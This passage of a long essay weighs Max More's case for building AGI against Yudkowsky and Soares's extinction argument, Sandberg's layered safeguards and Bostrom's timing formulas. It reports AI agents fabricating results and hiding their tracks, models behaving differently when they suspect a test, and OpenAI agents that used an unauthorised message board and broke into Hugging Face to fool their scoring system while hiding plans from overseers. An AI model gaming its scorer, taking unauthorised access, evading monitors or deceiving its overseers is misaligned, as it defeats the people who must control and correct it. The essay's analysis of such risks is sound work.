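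Under More's principle, supporters of the ban initially bear the burden of proof. They would have to estimate the medical progress lost and treat deaths from ageing as seriously as deaths from machines. They could count substitutes in their favour, such as special-purpose AI that kept working on disease. They would then have to show that the danger was both severe and significantly probable. Severity would be easy to show, because More lets regulators discount a harm that people could adapt to, and people could not adapt to extinction.

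The case for the ban then depends on the probability of extinction. Someone who puts it at one in a million would reject the ban as disproportionate, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that extinction is close to certain would find that the same principle supports the ban, and perhaps a longer one. Someone in between would find that More's own priorities conflict. He ranks immediate and more certain threats above distant and less certain ones, which favours the fight against ageing. But he also ranks irreversible harms above passing ones, which favours caution about AGI. If a ban were still justified, it would probably be narrower, limited to the most dangerous projects and reviewed well before the tenth year.

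More's proactionary principle mainly affects decisions when the odds are unknown. The burden of proof then decides the matter, and More's rule is to go ahead. The principle does not show that AGI should be built, and Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance.

### Wood's reply

David Wood read More's essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" in June 2023 and disagreed with it on three points. He thought More had left readers with only two options, stopping out of fear or hurrying towards the benefits. Wood compared AGI to a green valley on the far side of a dangerous river. A traveller could look for a narrower place to cross, or build a bridge, instead of turning back or plunging in. Wood called this third option responsible development.

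More denied this, and the safety measures in his essay support his denial. But Wood's picture reveals a gap in the argument from ageing. The argument shows that delay does harm, yet a traveller can accept that harm for the time it takes to build a bridge. To rule this out, More would have to show that the time gained by a delay would be wasted.

Their disagreement about probability is easier to settle. The writer Rohit Krishnan had listed eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, and More borrowed his list. The AI must be truly intelligent, agentic (able to pursue goals by itself), able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving, and deceptive. If all eight are necessary, you multiply their probabilities. At 50% each, the result is about 0.4%.

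Wood objected that there are many routes to disaster, including design flaws, hacking, bad configuration and unforeseen clashes between AIs, so you should add their probabilities instead. With five independent routes of 5% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 23%, slightly less than the 25% you get by adding them.

Multiplying the probabilities also misleads because the eight conditions are correlated. An AI that is intelligent, agentic and deceptive is much more likely to be uncontrollable than one picked at random. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 43%. Some of the conditions may not be necessary, either. Wood had proposed five minimum conditions that March: software that can affect the real world, has access to means of serious harm, works in ways people may fail to anticipate, can foresee and counter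 what people do, and acts fast or stealthily enough to avoid being switched off in time. His list does not include uniqueness, self-improvement or an alien morality.

Within three days, More conceded part of this. He replied to Wood that he had been uneasy about multiplying, and that in the essay he had listed obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He accepted that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but said he was writing about one specific doom scenario. His reply keeps the essay consistent, but it also means the essay could not show that the total risk is small.

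Wood's third objection was to More's picture of regulation as treating every innovation as guilty until proven innocent. Wood distinguished "harm", which is local and teaches people something, from "ruin", which is global. He was happy to let people make harmful mistakes, but wanted much stricter rules where a mistake could be ruinous. This is very close to the priority More himself gives to irreversible harms.

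More answered that regulators don't behave as Wood would like, citing the economist Gordon Tullock on the incentives of public agencies and American nuclear regulation as an example. The history partly supports him. According to Marginal Revolution's *No Doing, No Learning* (2026), the cost of building early American reactors, excluding interest, fell by 81% between 1954 and 1968, then rose by 187% for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. The rise started well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused it. But it also started before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency More blames, opened in 1975, so the agency can't have started it either. In any case, a badly run nuclear regulator deprived people of cheap electricity, while Wood was worried about a mistake that nobody would survive.

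### Brakes on the singularity

More's preference for learning by experiment makes sense only if mistakes come slowly enough, and stay small enough, for people to correct them. His *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* (June 2025) gives reasons to expect this. It predicts a "surge" of progress rather than a sudden explosion, which is slower than either doomers or enthusiasts tend to expect.

Many of the obstacles to rapid change that More describes are economic and social. Electricity and the personal computer took a long time to raise productivity, because firms had to reorganise around them. Software for tracking customers does little good until salespeople trust one another enough to share their leads. Countries regulate AI differently, and people are slow to trust new things. More also doubts that human-level AI would automatically turn into superintelligence. He argues that thinking faster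 would not by itself help a machine understand intelligence better, and that even a superintelligence would have to work with humans in an existing economy.

That August, in *The Non-Singular Singularity*, More distinguished several ideas that people call "the singularity", as he had done years earlier in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. They included accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a prediction horizon, the point beyond which nobody can foresee events. He asked whether people could keep the accelerating change and avoid the other two, which suggests that he does not want AGI regardless of the consequences. A reader commented that American productivity grew by 110% from 1950 to 1985 but by only 79% from 1985 to 2020. Someone who appears to be More agreed that growth had shown no sign of speeding up, but added that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break in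 the trend, which past figures could not rule out.

The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. According to a *Summary* of his paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", he grants that AI might become easier to improve after some breakthrough, such as the first emulation of a human brain, but sees no reason to think it would stay easy for long enough to produce superintelligence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues instead that AI could make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade.

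If More is right about the pace, the first serious failures will be limited, and engineers, insurers and courts will have time to respond. But most of his brakes slow the use of AI in offices, factories and hospitals. They slow AI research much less, since a few companies carry it out on their own computers. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new system doesn't slow the laboratory already building the next one. More's technical doubts, if correct, would mean slower research too, but they now look weaker than his other arguments. In his conversation with Prisco, he counted AI's help with mathematical proofs among the wonders of the present, and by December 2026 AI was finding proofs of famous conjectures itself.

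Slow change can also lead to a sudden event. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a book by Wood, borrows the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's image of a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside. The frost may take years to loosen the rock, but once it starts to roll, it is too late to choose which valley it rolls into. Wood concludes that people need to act while they can still influence events.

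The constraints that give More less reason to fear AGI also weaken his case for hurrying to build it. If clinical trials, regulators and habit set the pace of medicine, getting AGI ten years earlier might bring a cure for ageing forward by only two or three years.

### Would a ban need a world police?

More's last step is to argue that a mild ban would fail, because China and Russia would probably ignore it and might use the pause to catch up, while a ban strict enough to work would be tyrannical. In 2023 he called the proposed six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures even worse, "especially bombing data centers and jailing people for working on AI", as Cannon quotes him. He had already warned in 2006 that global regulation could impose the world's most restrictive policies on everyone, and had proposed industry standards, published scorecards and pressure from ethical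 investors instead. By 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he held that only a global authoritarian regime could really prevent AI development.

That is a prediction about enforcement and a value judgement about how much freedom is worth giving up for safety. The prediction looks doubtful for a treaty that covers only very large computing centres. Companies train the most advanced models on many thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers and use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and check how they were being used. A company director who broke the rules might go to prison, but the inspections would not affect a student with a laptop or a biologist with a modest model.

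An American bill of 2026 would work in a similar way. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes a halt to data centres and a ban on exporting AI computing equipment to countries that lack safeguards. The bill is also about jobs and electricity bills, so it is not a model for an AGI treaty, but it restricts buildings and machines rather than private life. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, under which the United States and China would bomb data centres in a country that defected, is far more dangerous, but the danger is war rather than the permanent surveillance of ordinary people.

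More's argument gets stronger over time, however. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the 2026 debate, Sandberg defended the power of dull bureaucratic treaties but observed that AI keeps getting more efficient, whereas a nuclear weapon still requires a large enrichment plant. Suppose that the computing power needed for a dangerous system halves every year. A project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, few enough to fit in a basement. Inspectors would have to search ever smaller premises, or governments would have to restrict research and publication as well. Even Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who largely agrees with Yudkowsky about the risk, thinks that a moratorium would fail to stop secret projects.

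So More's objection is weak against a short-term treaty on large data centres but fairly strong against a permanent ban. It could be weak or strong against a ten-year restriction, depending on how quickly the computing power needed to build AGI falls.

More also warned of a "hardware overhang". If chips kept improving and piling up during a pause, the first company to resume work could make a sudden leap instead of advancing in small steps. A treaty could largely avoid this by limiting the number of chips, but not if it let companies stockpile them and only forbade certain uses.

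Building AGI also puts freedom at risk. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told Clearer Thinking that anyone who kept control of a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and that he worries about this separately from extinction. Wood has the same fear about the few people who will control systems just short of AGI. In his argument from control, More considers only the powers of an arms inspector. Someone who puts liberty first has to compare those with the powers of a company or government that commands a superintelligence.

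## Why do other transhumanists think AGI would kill everyone?

Max More's case for AGI works only if AGI probably won't kill the people he wants it to save. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would kill everyone.

Their claim is narrower than the title. It covers superintelligence that someone builds with anything like present techniques, as a reader pointed out under Goertzel's reply to the book. On the book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once it understands far more. The institute makes much the same case in a shorter essay, MIRI's *The Problem*, which puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments step in soon. The argument has four steps:

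1. Engineers train AI instead of designing it, so they don't know what goes on inside.
2. Training makes an AI good at pursuing goals without settling which goals it pursues.
3. Nearly any set of goals gives an AI a reason to take resources and resist correction.
4. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win.

AGI comes into it because MIRI expects AI of human ability to lead quickly to superintelligence.

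### Can anyone see what an AI is aiming at?

A neural network starts out as billions of random numbers. A training program feeds it text, compares its output with the output the engineers want, and works out for each number whether a slight increase or decrease would have brought the two closer. It adjusts all the numbers accordingly, then repeats the process over and over. The engineers wrote the training program, but nobody chose the resulting numbers, and nobody can say what most of them do.

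By contrast, the engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained every number in it, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. According to the same page, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and later told the British Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on reading neural networks, answered that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false. One of the firm's partners eventually admitted the claim was untrue.

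The research Nanda leads is called interpretability. Yudkowsky and Soares admire it, and in late 2024 Yudkowsky applauded a demonstration by the laboratory Transluce. A language model kept answering that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that parts of the network associated with dates and Bible verses were active, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date. When they suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. But a programmer could have fixed a similar mistake in ordinary software in minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares's rough guess was that interpretability was between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needed to be.

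In May 2026, The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* described an Anthropic tool that uses two networks. One translates a model's internal activity into English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the translation. Anthropic trains them together until the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the tool's translation of its internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

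In October, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire announced that researchers could now understand most neurons in even the largest language models. In a preliminary audit of one model, he estimated that about 90% of the units he counted had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the work was important but that some of the excitement was overdone. He judged that Yudkowsky had slightly lowered his estimate of the danger.

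Earlier breakthroughs in interpretability have disappointed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that researchers found a promising way in 2023 to match combinations of neurons to concepts. By 2025, methods that worked on very simple networks had failed on real language models, and teams mapping the same AI had reported different results. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the field's most senior researchers, has said that much of what neural networks contain may be impossible to observe.

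The black-box claim is weaker than it was when the book came out, because researchers can now sometimes identify reasoning inside a model that does not appear in its text. But the argument requires only that researchers can't inspect a leading model and certify what goals it will pursue in a new situation, which is still true.

People also disagree about how much it would help to get better at reading models' thoughts. Hyperdimensional says advanced interpretability would let engineers turn down whatever produces cheating and deception, and watch a model's thoughts while it works. MIRI doubts that bad behaviour has any separate machinery to turn down, because it thinks the persistence that makes an AI useful would also make it dangerous. It also warns that if trainers reject every model whose thoughts look dangerous, they may end up with one whose dangerous thoughts they can't detect.

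### Does training decide what an AI wants?

When Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers towards some outcome and adapts when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish wants to win in this sense. MIRI expects AI companies to keep strengthening this tendency in their systems, because customers will pay for an AI that finishes a long task despite setbacks.

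It is difficult to choose which outcome an AI will pursue. Developers usually have people rate an AI's answers, then train it to give answers like the ones they rate highly. An AI that cares about honesty will earn good ratings, but so will one that cares about pleasing the raters or looking honest. The ratings can't distinguish between these AIs until a situation arises in which they behave differently, and by then the AI may be too powerful to retrain.

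The main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people pass on their genes, including a taste for sugar and fat, which were once good signs of nourishing food. People kept that taste after they invented junk food, even though it no longer served that purpose. Soares told Clearer Thinking that, for similar reasons, the helpfulness of today's AIs probably won't carry over to the future.

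Goertzel challenges this step in his reply to the book. As in 2010, he accepts that a mind picked at random would probably not care about people, but he says nobody will pick one that way. He expects people to create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He also thinks intelligence and values develop together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more warmth, and humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals. Language models also respond when people train them to behave well. Goertzel grants that a machine could understand the universe deeply and still pursue some narrow, psychopathic goal, but he sees no reason to think it likely.

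His first point answers part of MIRI's case well. MIRI compares building superintelligence to a lottery in which most tickets lose, because most possible goals would be bad for humans. But the number of bad goals matters only if training selects goals more or less blindly. If training strongly favours human-like goals, the odds could be quite good. The lottery comparison therefore adds little to MIRI's argument, which has to depend on the claim that training produces unreliable substitutes for what the trainers intended.

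Goertzel's evidence from animals is less convincing. Mammals nurse their young and many live in groups, which may explain their warmth better than their intelligence does, and no AI has grown up that way. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans investigate new things partly because they enjoy it, but a machine could investigate simply because the results are useful. Similarly, a machine might predict people's feelings very accurately without sharing any of them.

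Another difficulty for Goertzel is that he is defending a kind of AGI that hardly anyone is building. He thinks language models lack the structure needed for human-level AGI, and his own project, Hyperon, takes a different approach, with self-understanding and moral agency as design goals. If he is right, the argument in the book doesn't apply to the AGI that people eventually build. But if the large companies build AGI first with neural networks, most of what he says about Hyperon is no reason to think that AGI would be safe. His remaining argument would be that training does influence how language models behave.

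Training AI models to behave well works, but not reliably. In May 2026 the research nonprofit METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents made up results and some tried to cover their tracks, though all the large developers had trained their models not to do such things. But 44 is small compared with the number of tasks agents perform, and no one knows how many incidents went unnoticed. The incidents are therefore good evidence that training sometimes fails, but a poor basis for estimating how often.

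### Why many goals would be no safer than one

Critics of Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine, which has a single goal, often object that no real mind is so simple. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and expect an AI's goals to be numerous, tangled and strange, but they don't think this would make it less dangerous.

Very different goals call for the same first steps. An AI needs energy and computers whether it wants to prove theorems, collect odd shapes, or do a thousand things at once. It will also achieve less if someone switches it off or retrains it to want something else, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death or hate anyone. MIRI gives three ways this could kill people: an AI could use up the air, water and sunlight they live on, kill them so they can't build a rival AI, or make the planet too hot with waste heat from its industry.

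AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an AI would have little use for unlimited control if it were easy to satisfy or cared only about the near future. Engineers could try to give AI such goals, but they would have to rely on the same unreliable training, and commercial demand would push them toward AI that keeps working on long projects.

An AI with a mixture of goals might also have some concern for people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several reasons why a little concern would not be enough. Suppose engineers gave a superintelligence every human value except the love of novelty. It might make everyone relive the same excellent day forever. Or suppose it wanted to preserve humanity in the way that many people want to preserve nature. Many nature lovers would remove the parasites that eat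 animals alive, and an AI might likewise want to change humans before preserving them.

The best reply came from a commenter on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, who pointed out that sparing humanity might take less than a trillionth of an advanced civilisation's resources. A trillionth of what humanity now produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about. The commenter argued that even a very faint preference for keeping people alive would therefore outweigh the gain from using their atoms. The essay grants that horses survived the car because some people like horses, but adds that nobody knows how to make an AI like people in that way.

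After this exchange, the claim that everyone would die is less secure than the claim that everyone would lose control. An AI with a faint preference for keeping humans alive might well spare some, but they would have no say in their future. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these survivors would live in something like a terrarium. By Bostrom's definition, that would still be an existential disaster. But someone whose main aim is to avoid dying of old age might well prefer such a life, if it were comfortable, to death.

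More also asks why all AI systems should turn on people when several companies are building them with different data and methods. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require the systems to share a goal, only to have goals that people get in the way of. If the systems could make credible bargains, they might divide up the world between them instead of fighting, and give people no say. More's question is still fair, because a single capable AI that did care about people could warn them or bargain on their behalf. That would require at least one developer to succeed at alignment, so the doomers are right only if every developer fails or the aligned AI is too weak to matter.

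### Would a superintelligence win?

MIRI describes a superintelligence as being, at minimum, like a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than people. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity much as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

More and Anders Sandberg both object that thinking is only part of the work, since machines have to be built and drugs tested in the ordinary world. MIRI agrees that a car that went a hundred times faster wouldn't let anyone do the shopping a hundred times faster. But it replies that minds that find every experiment slow would simulate a great deal and run few tests, as designers of space probes do, and would work with microbes or tiny machines that reproduce quickly. Nobody knows how much time this would save. MIRI's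 case doesn't depend on the full ten-thousandfold speedup, though, because an AI could prepare in secret and choose when to act.

In the debate of January 2026, More said that language models had not yet done anything truly novel. He was doubting whether present methods lead to superintelligence at all, and the events of the following months counted against that doubt. In an open letter to a sceptic, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that in 2022 people were still discussing why GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two. He compared this with a recent OpenAI model's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

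Results like this support the fourth step because they remove one reason to think that AI will stop at the level of its human teachers. They are much weaker evidence about an AI's goals. It is also unusually easy to use an untrusted AI in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line whatever the AI's goals. No computer can check a plan to reorganise a hospital, or the next model's values, in this way. More can also fairly reply that an AI that learns from instant checking will advance more slowly in biology, where checking an idea can take years.

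He and Goertzel also have some support for their view that progress will be gradual. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. On LessWrong, one critic replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, and a defender conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The critic thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years with AI of roughly human ability before anything far beyond it, because that AI could help with the safety work.

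### Can approximate safety be good enough?

Sandberg doubts that anyone will prove a superintelligence safe, and he doesn't think anyone has to. He relies instead on redundancy, which can mean a majority vote or safeguards that catch what others miss. Suppose an AI company has five safeguards, and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, only one such act in 100,000 gets past all five.

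The calculation changes if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose one dangerous act in a hundred is of a kind that none of them can recognise. Then at least one in a hundred gets through, however many safeguards of the same sort are added. An intelligent opponent makes matters worse because, unlike a bridge or an aeroplane, it will look for the acts that the safeguards miss.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people must get superintelligence right on the first try that counts. Engineers can test safeguards only on AIs too weak to defeat them, but will then have to rely on those safeguards with an AI that could. In the exchange about *The Problem*, a defender compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Years of experience with the baby dragon help only if what worked on the baby also works on the adult, whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade. If two dozen things change along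 the way, careful keepers might notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six, but the other six would still surprise them.

The critic in the same exchange agreed that there would be a first critical try, but disagreed that it would probably fail. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. So anyone who argues that a safety method will fail under new conditions needs to say which difference will break it.

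The two nearly agreed on one such difference. If an AI is already working against its makers, good behaviour in tests is very weak evidence that it is safe, because it will behave well until it can win. The critic accepted this but thought that researchers could probably prevent such an AI from arising. Recent evidence favours the doomers. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's translation tool found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised a test, though in most of the 16 the model hardly ever said so. The Decoder also described a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo, in which models took more covert actions once researchers removed the thought of being tested from their reasoning. That is a long way from plotting a takeover, but it means that some good test results come from models that suspect a test. This makes it harder to know how well Sandberg's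 layers work, since people use such tests to measure them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been giving the agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. Three outside researchers spent several days at OpenAI and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

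About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they were looking for ways to make the automated scoring system accept cheats as solutions, and that they attacked to learn more about how to fool it. Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the good of the group. One wrote "We should obey collective" before running an experiment that would make it fail.

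This is about as clear an example of the argument's second step as anyone could expect from a system that isn't superintelligent. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve problems, but they pursued the score instead. The episode also gives some support to the third step. The agents took access that nobody had given them because it was useful for what they were doing, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they tried to keep their plans secret. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz called the episode "exactly what has been predicted".

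This also counts against Sandberg's position, at least as regards current practice. OpenAI had barriers between the agents, and between the agents and the internet, as well as staff who were supposed to notice trouble. All of these failed together, and the agents' activities went unnoticed for two months. A defender of layered safety can reply that the layers were poor and that OpenAI has since strengthened them. They can also say that the world got a warning and the harm was bearable, which is how learning from mistakes is meant to work.

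The incident is less informative about More's question because the agents, though they cooperated on a large scale, all came from one company and were working on similar tasks. Nobody has yet seen whether models from rival developers would also cooperate, or would report each other.

The episode does not show that the agents were indifferent to human life, or that they could have won a conflict with people trying to stop them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but this was an impression she had no scale to measure. OpenAI restricted the investigation to one week of the two months. The team had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied on an AI model that had itself taken part in the hacking. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations,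 so the account of their motives is less certain than the account of what they did.

### What would change their minds?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found that experts differ mainly on how fast AI will progress and whether people can keep control of it. Those who expect superintelligence within a few years still disagree about control.

One complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares is that no evidence could count against their theory. A critique on 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* reading list is titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". If AIs misbehave, the theory seems confirmed, and if they behave well, they may be waiting. But if misbehaviour supports the theory, its absence must count against it to some degree. Suppose you think the theory has an even chance of being right, and that an incident like the one at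 Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening by now if it is right and a 20% chance if the rival view is. Then the incident should raise your confidence in the theory to 75%, and its absence should have lowered it to 33%. A doomer who treats the Hugging Face incident as strong evidence has to accept that several years of good behaviour, from capable models that couldn't tell they were being watched, would be evidence for the other side.

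The main factual questions are these, with observations that people could make before anyone builds a superintelligence:

| Question | Would favour Yudkowsky and Soares | Would favour their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read an AI's aims from its insides? | Auditors clear a model, and it later turns out to have hidden aims | Auditors keep finding aims that other researchers planted secretly, and correctly predict behaviour in new situations |
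| Do trained values last as AI becomes more capable? | Newer models cheat as much as older ones and hide it better | Serious misconduct keeps falling, even when models can't recognise a test |
| Would an AI with odd goals still spare people? | Models sacrifice strangers' interests for tiny gains in their tasks | Models accept small losses to protect people whom nobody told them to protect |
| Would differently trained AIs combine against people? | Models from rival companies collude against their operators | Models expose one another's misconduct even when collusion would pay |
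| Do safeguards carry over to stronger AI? | Methods that worked on one generation regularly fail on the next | The same methods hold for several generations, as their designers forecast |
| How long will AI stay near human level? | AI goes from matching the best researchers to far surpassing them within months | It takes years, and AI does useful safety work in the meantime |

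## Can years of life gained be weighed against the risk of extinction?

Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone, but even people who agreed on the probability would have to decide whether the risk was worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom argues that even a high chance of extinction can be worth accepting for the people now alive, and that they would usually do best to wait only a few years for AI to become safer.

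He rejects the popular comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who puts the revolver down is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient who will die of the disease without surgery but might die sooner on the operating table.

The answer depends heavily on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, which makes extinction far worse than the deaths of those alive at the time. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout the paper and leaves the impersonal one for future work. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether the world is a computer simulation.

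### Now or never

Suppose there are only two choices, to launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Accidents and other misfortunes would still kill people, but on average they would live about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

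(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, the average person could expect 140 years, more than three times what they have now. So even MIRI's estimate, "upward of 90%", would not rule out a launch on this reckoning.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence cannot stop ageing and adds only 20 years of life, for a total of 60. Then (1 − x) × 60 must exceed 40, so x must be below about 33%.

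Bostrom's general formula also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, here 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life before the launch.
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the death rate stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so the formula compares 40 years at the old quality of life with a chance of 1,400 years at the new quality. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit on acceptable risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%, or from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case.

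In these formulas, x is the chance that everyone dies. This may be lower than the chance that the AI is misaligned because, as Bostrom notes, a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive. If it kept everyone alive for centuries in the terrarium that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, this would count as a success in the simple model.

### How long to wait

A patient who prefers surgery to no surgery may still want to wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes.

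Suppose the risk of extinction from launching AGI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value every year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing a launch that had a 50% chance of going well. That is a loss of 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10%, waiting another year would lower it by only 1 point, while the loss from deaths would be 2.25 points. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk is near 19%.

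The paper's first appendix gives the exact rule, which is to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress expressed as continuous decay. For a fall of 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the rule gives 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6%. The risk takes ln(0.5 / 0.186) / 0.105 years to get there from 50%, which is about 9.4 years and matches the paper's table. By waiting, people raise their life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though roughly a fifth of them die before the launch.

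The threshold of 18.6% is the same whatever the starting risk. Someone who starts at 95% just waits longer to reach it. The best waiting times for other cases are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
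| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula gives 31.4.

The optimal wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The top right corner implies that someone who thinks superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research is getting nowhere, should launch it today, since a 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average. Most doomers would take this as a sign that life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise.

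The table also treats the speed of safety research as a given, although money and effort can change it. If the risk starts at 50%, raising its yearly fall from 10% to 50% would shorten the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lower the risk at launch from about 19% to about 3%. Both More and Yudkowsky should prefer that, if anyone can achieve it. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economic study, finds that spending nothing on prevention makes sense essentially only when the risk is low and the available methods don't work. It compares the problem with Covid-19, which an earlier model estimated society would be willing to pay 28% of a year's national income to avoid, assuming that the virus would kill 0.44% of people.

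### Impatience and caution

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year of life now. Many people care less about what happens later, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years about as much as 18.

People may also dislike risk. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom represents this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, with the rate of decline set to a moderate value from health economics research.

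His formulas give these results as the assumptions are added one at a time. The last two columns are for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
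| Also moderate dislike of risk | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Bostrom concludes that such changes move the answer in predictable directions without overturning it. This is fair for the waiting times, which stay between about 7 and 11 years, but less so for the now-or-never choice. Only someone who cares as much about the year 3000 as about next year should accept a 97% risk in that case, and an ordinary discount rate cuts the acceptable risk by more than half.

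Discounting does not always favour delay. If life after the launch would be far better than life now, impatient people want to reach it sooner.

Some readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it more or less was, but replied that his fuller models don't depend on it. The arithmetic supports this, since with a 3% discount rate even an endless life would raise the limit only from 44% to 45%.

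### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

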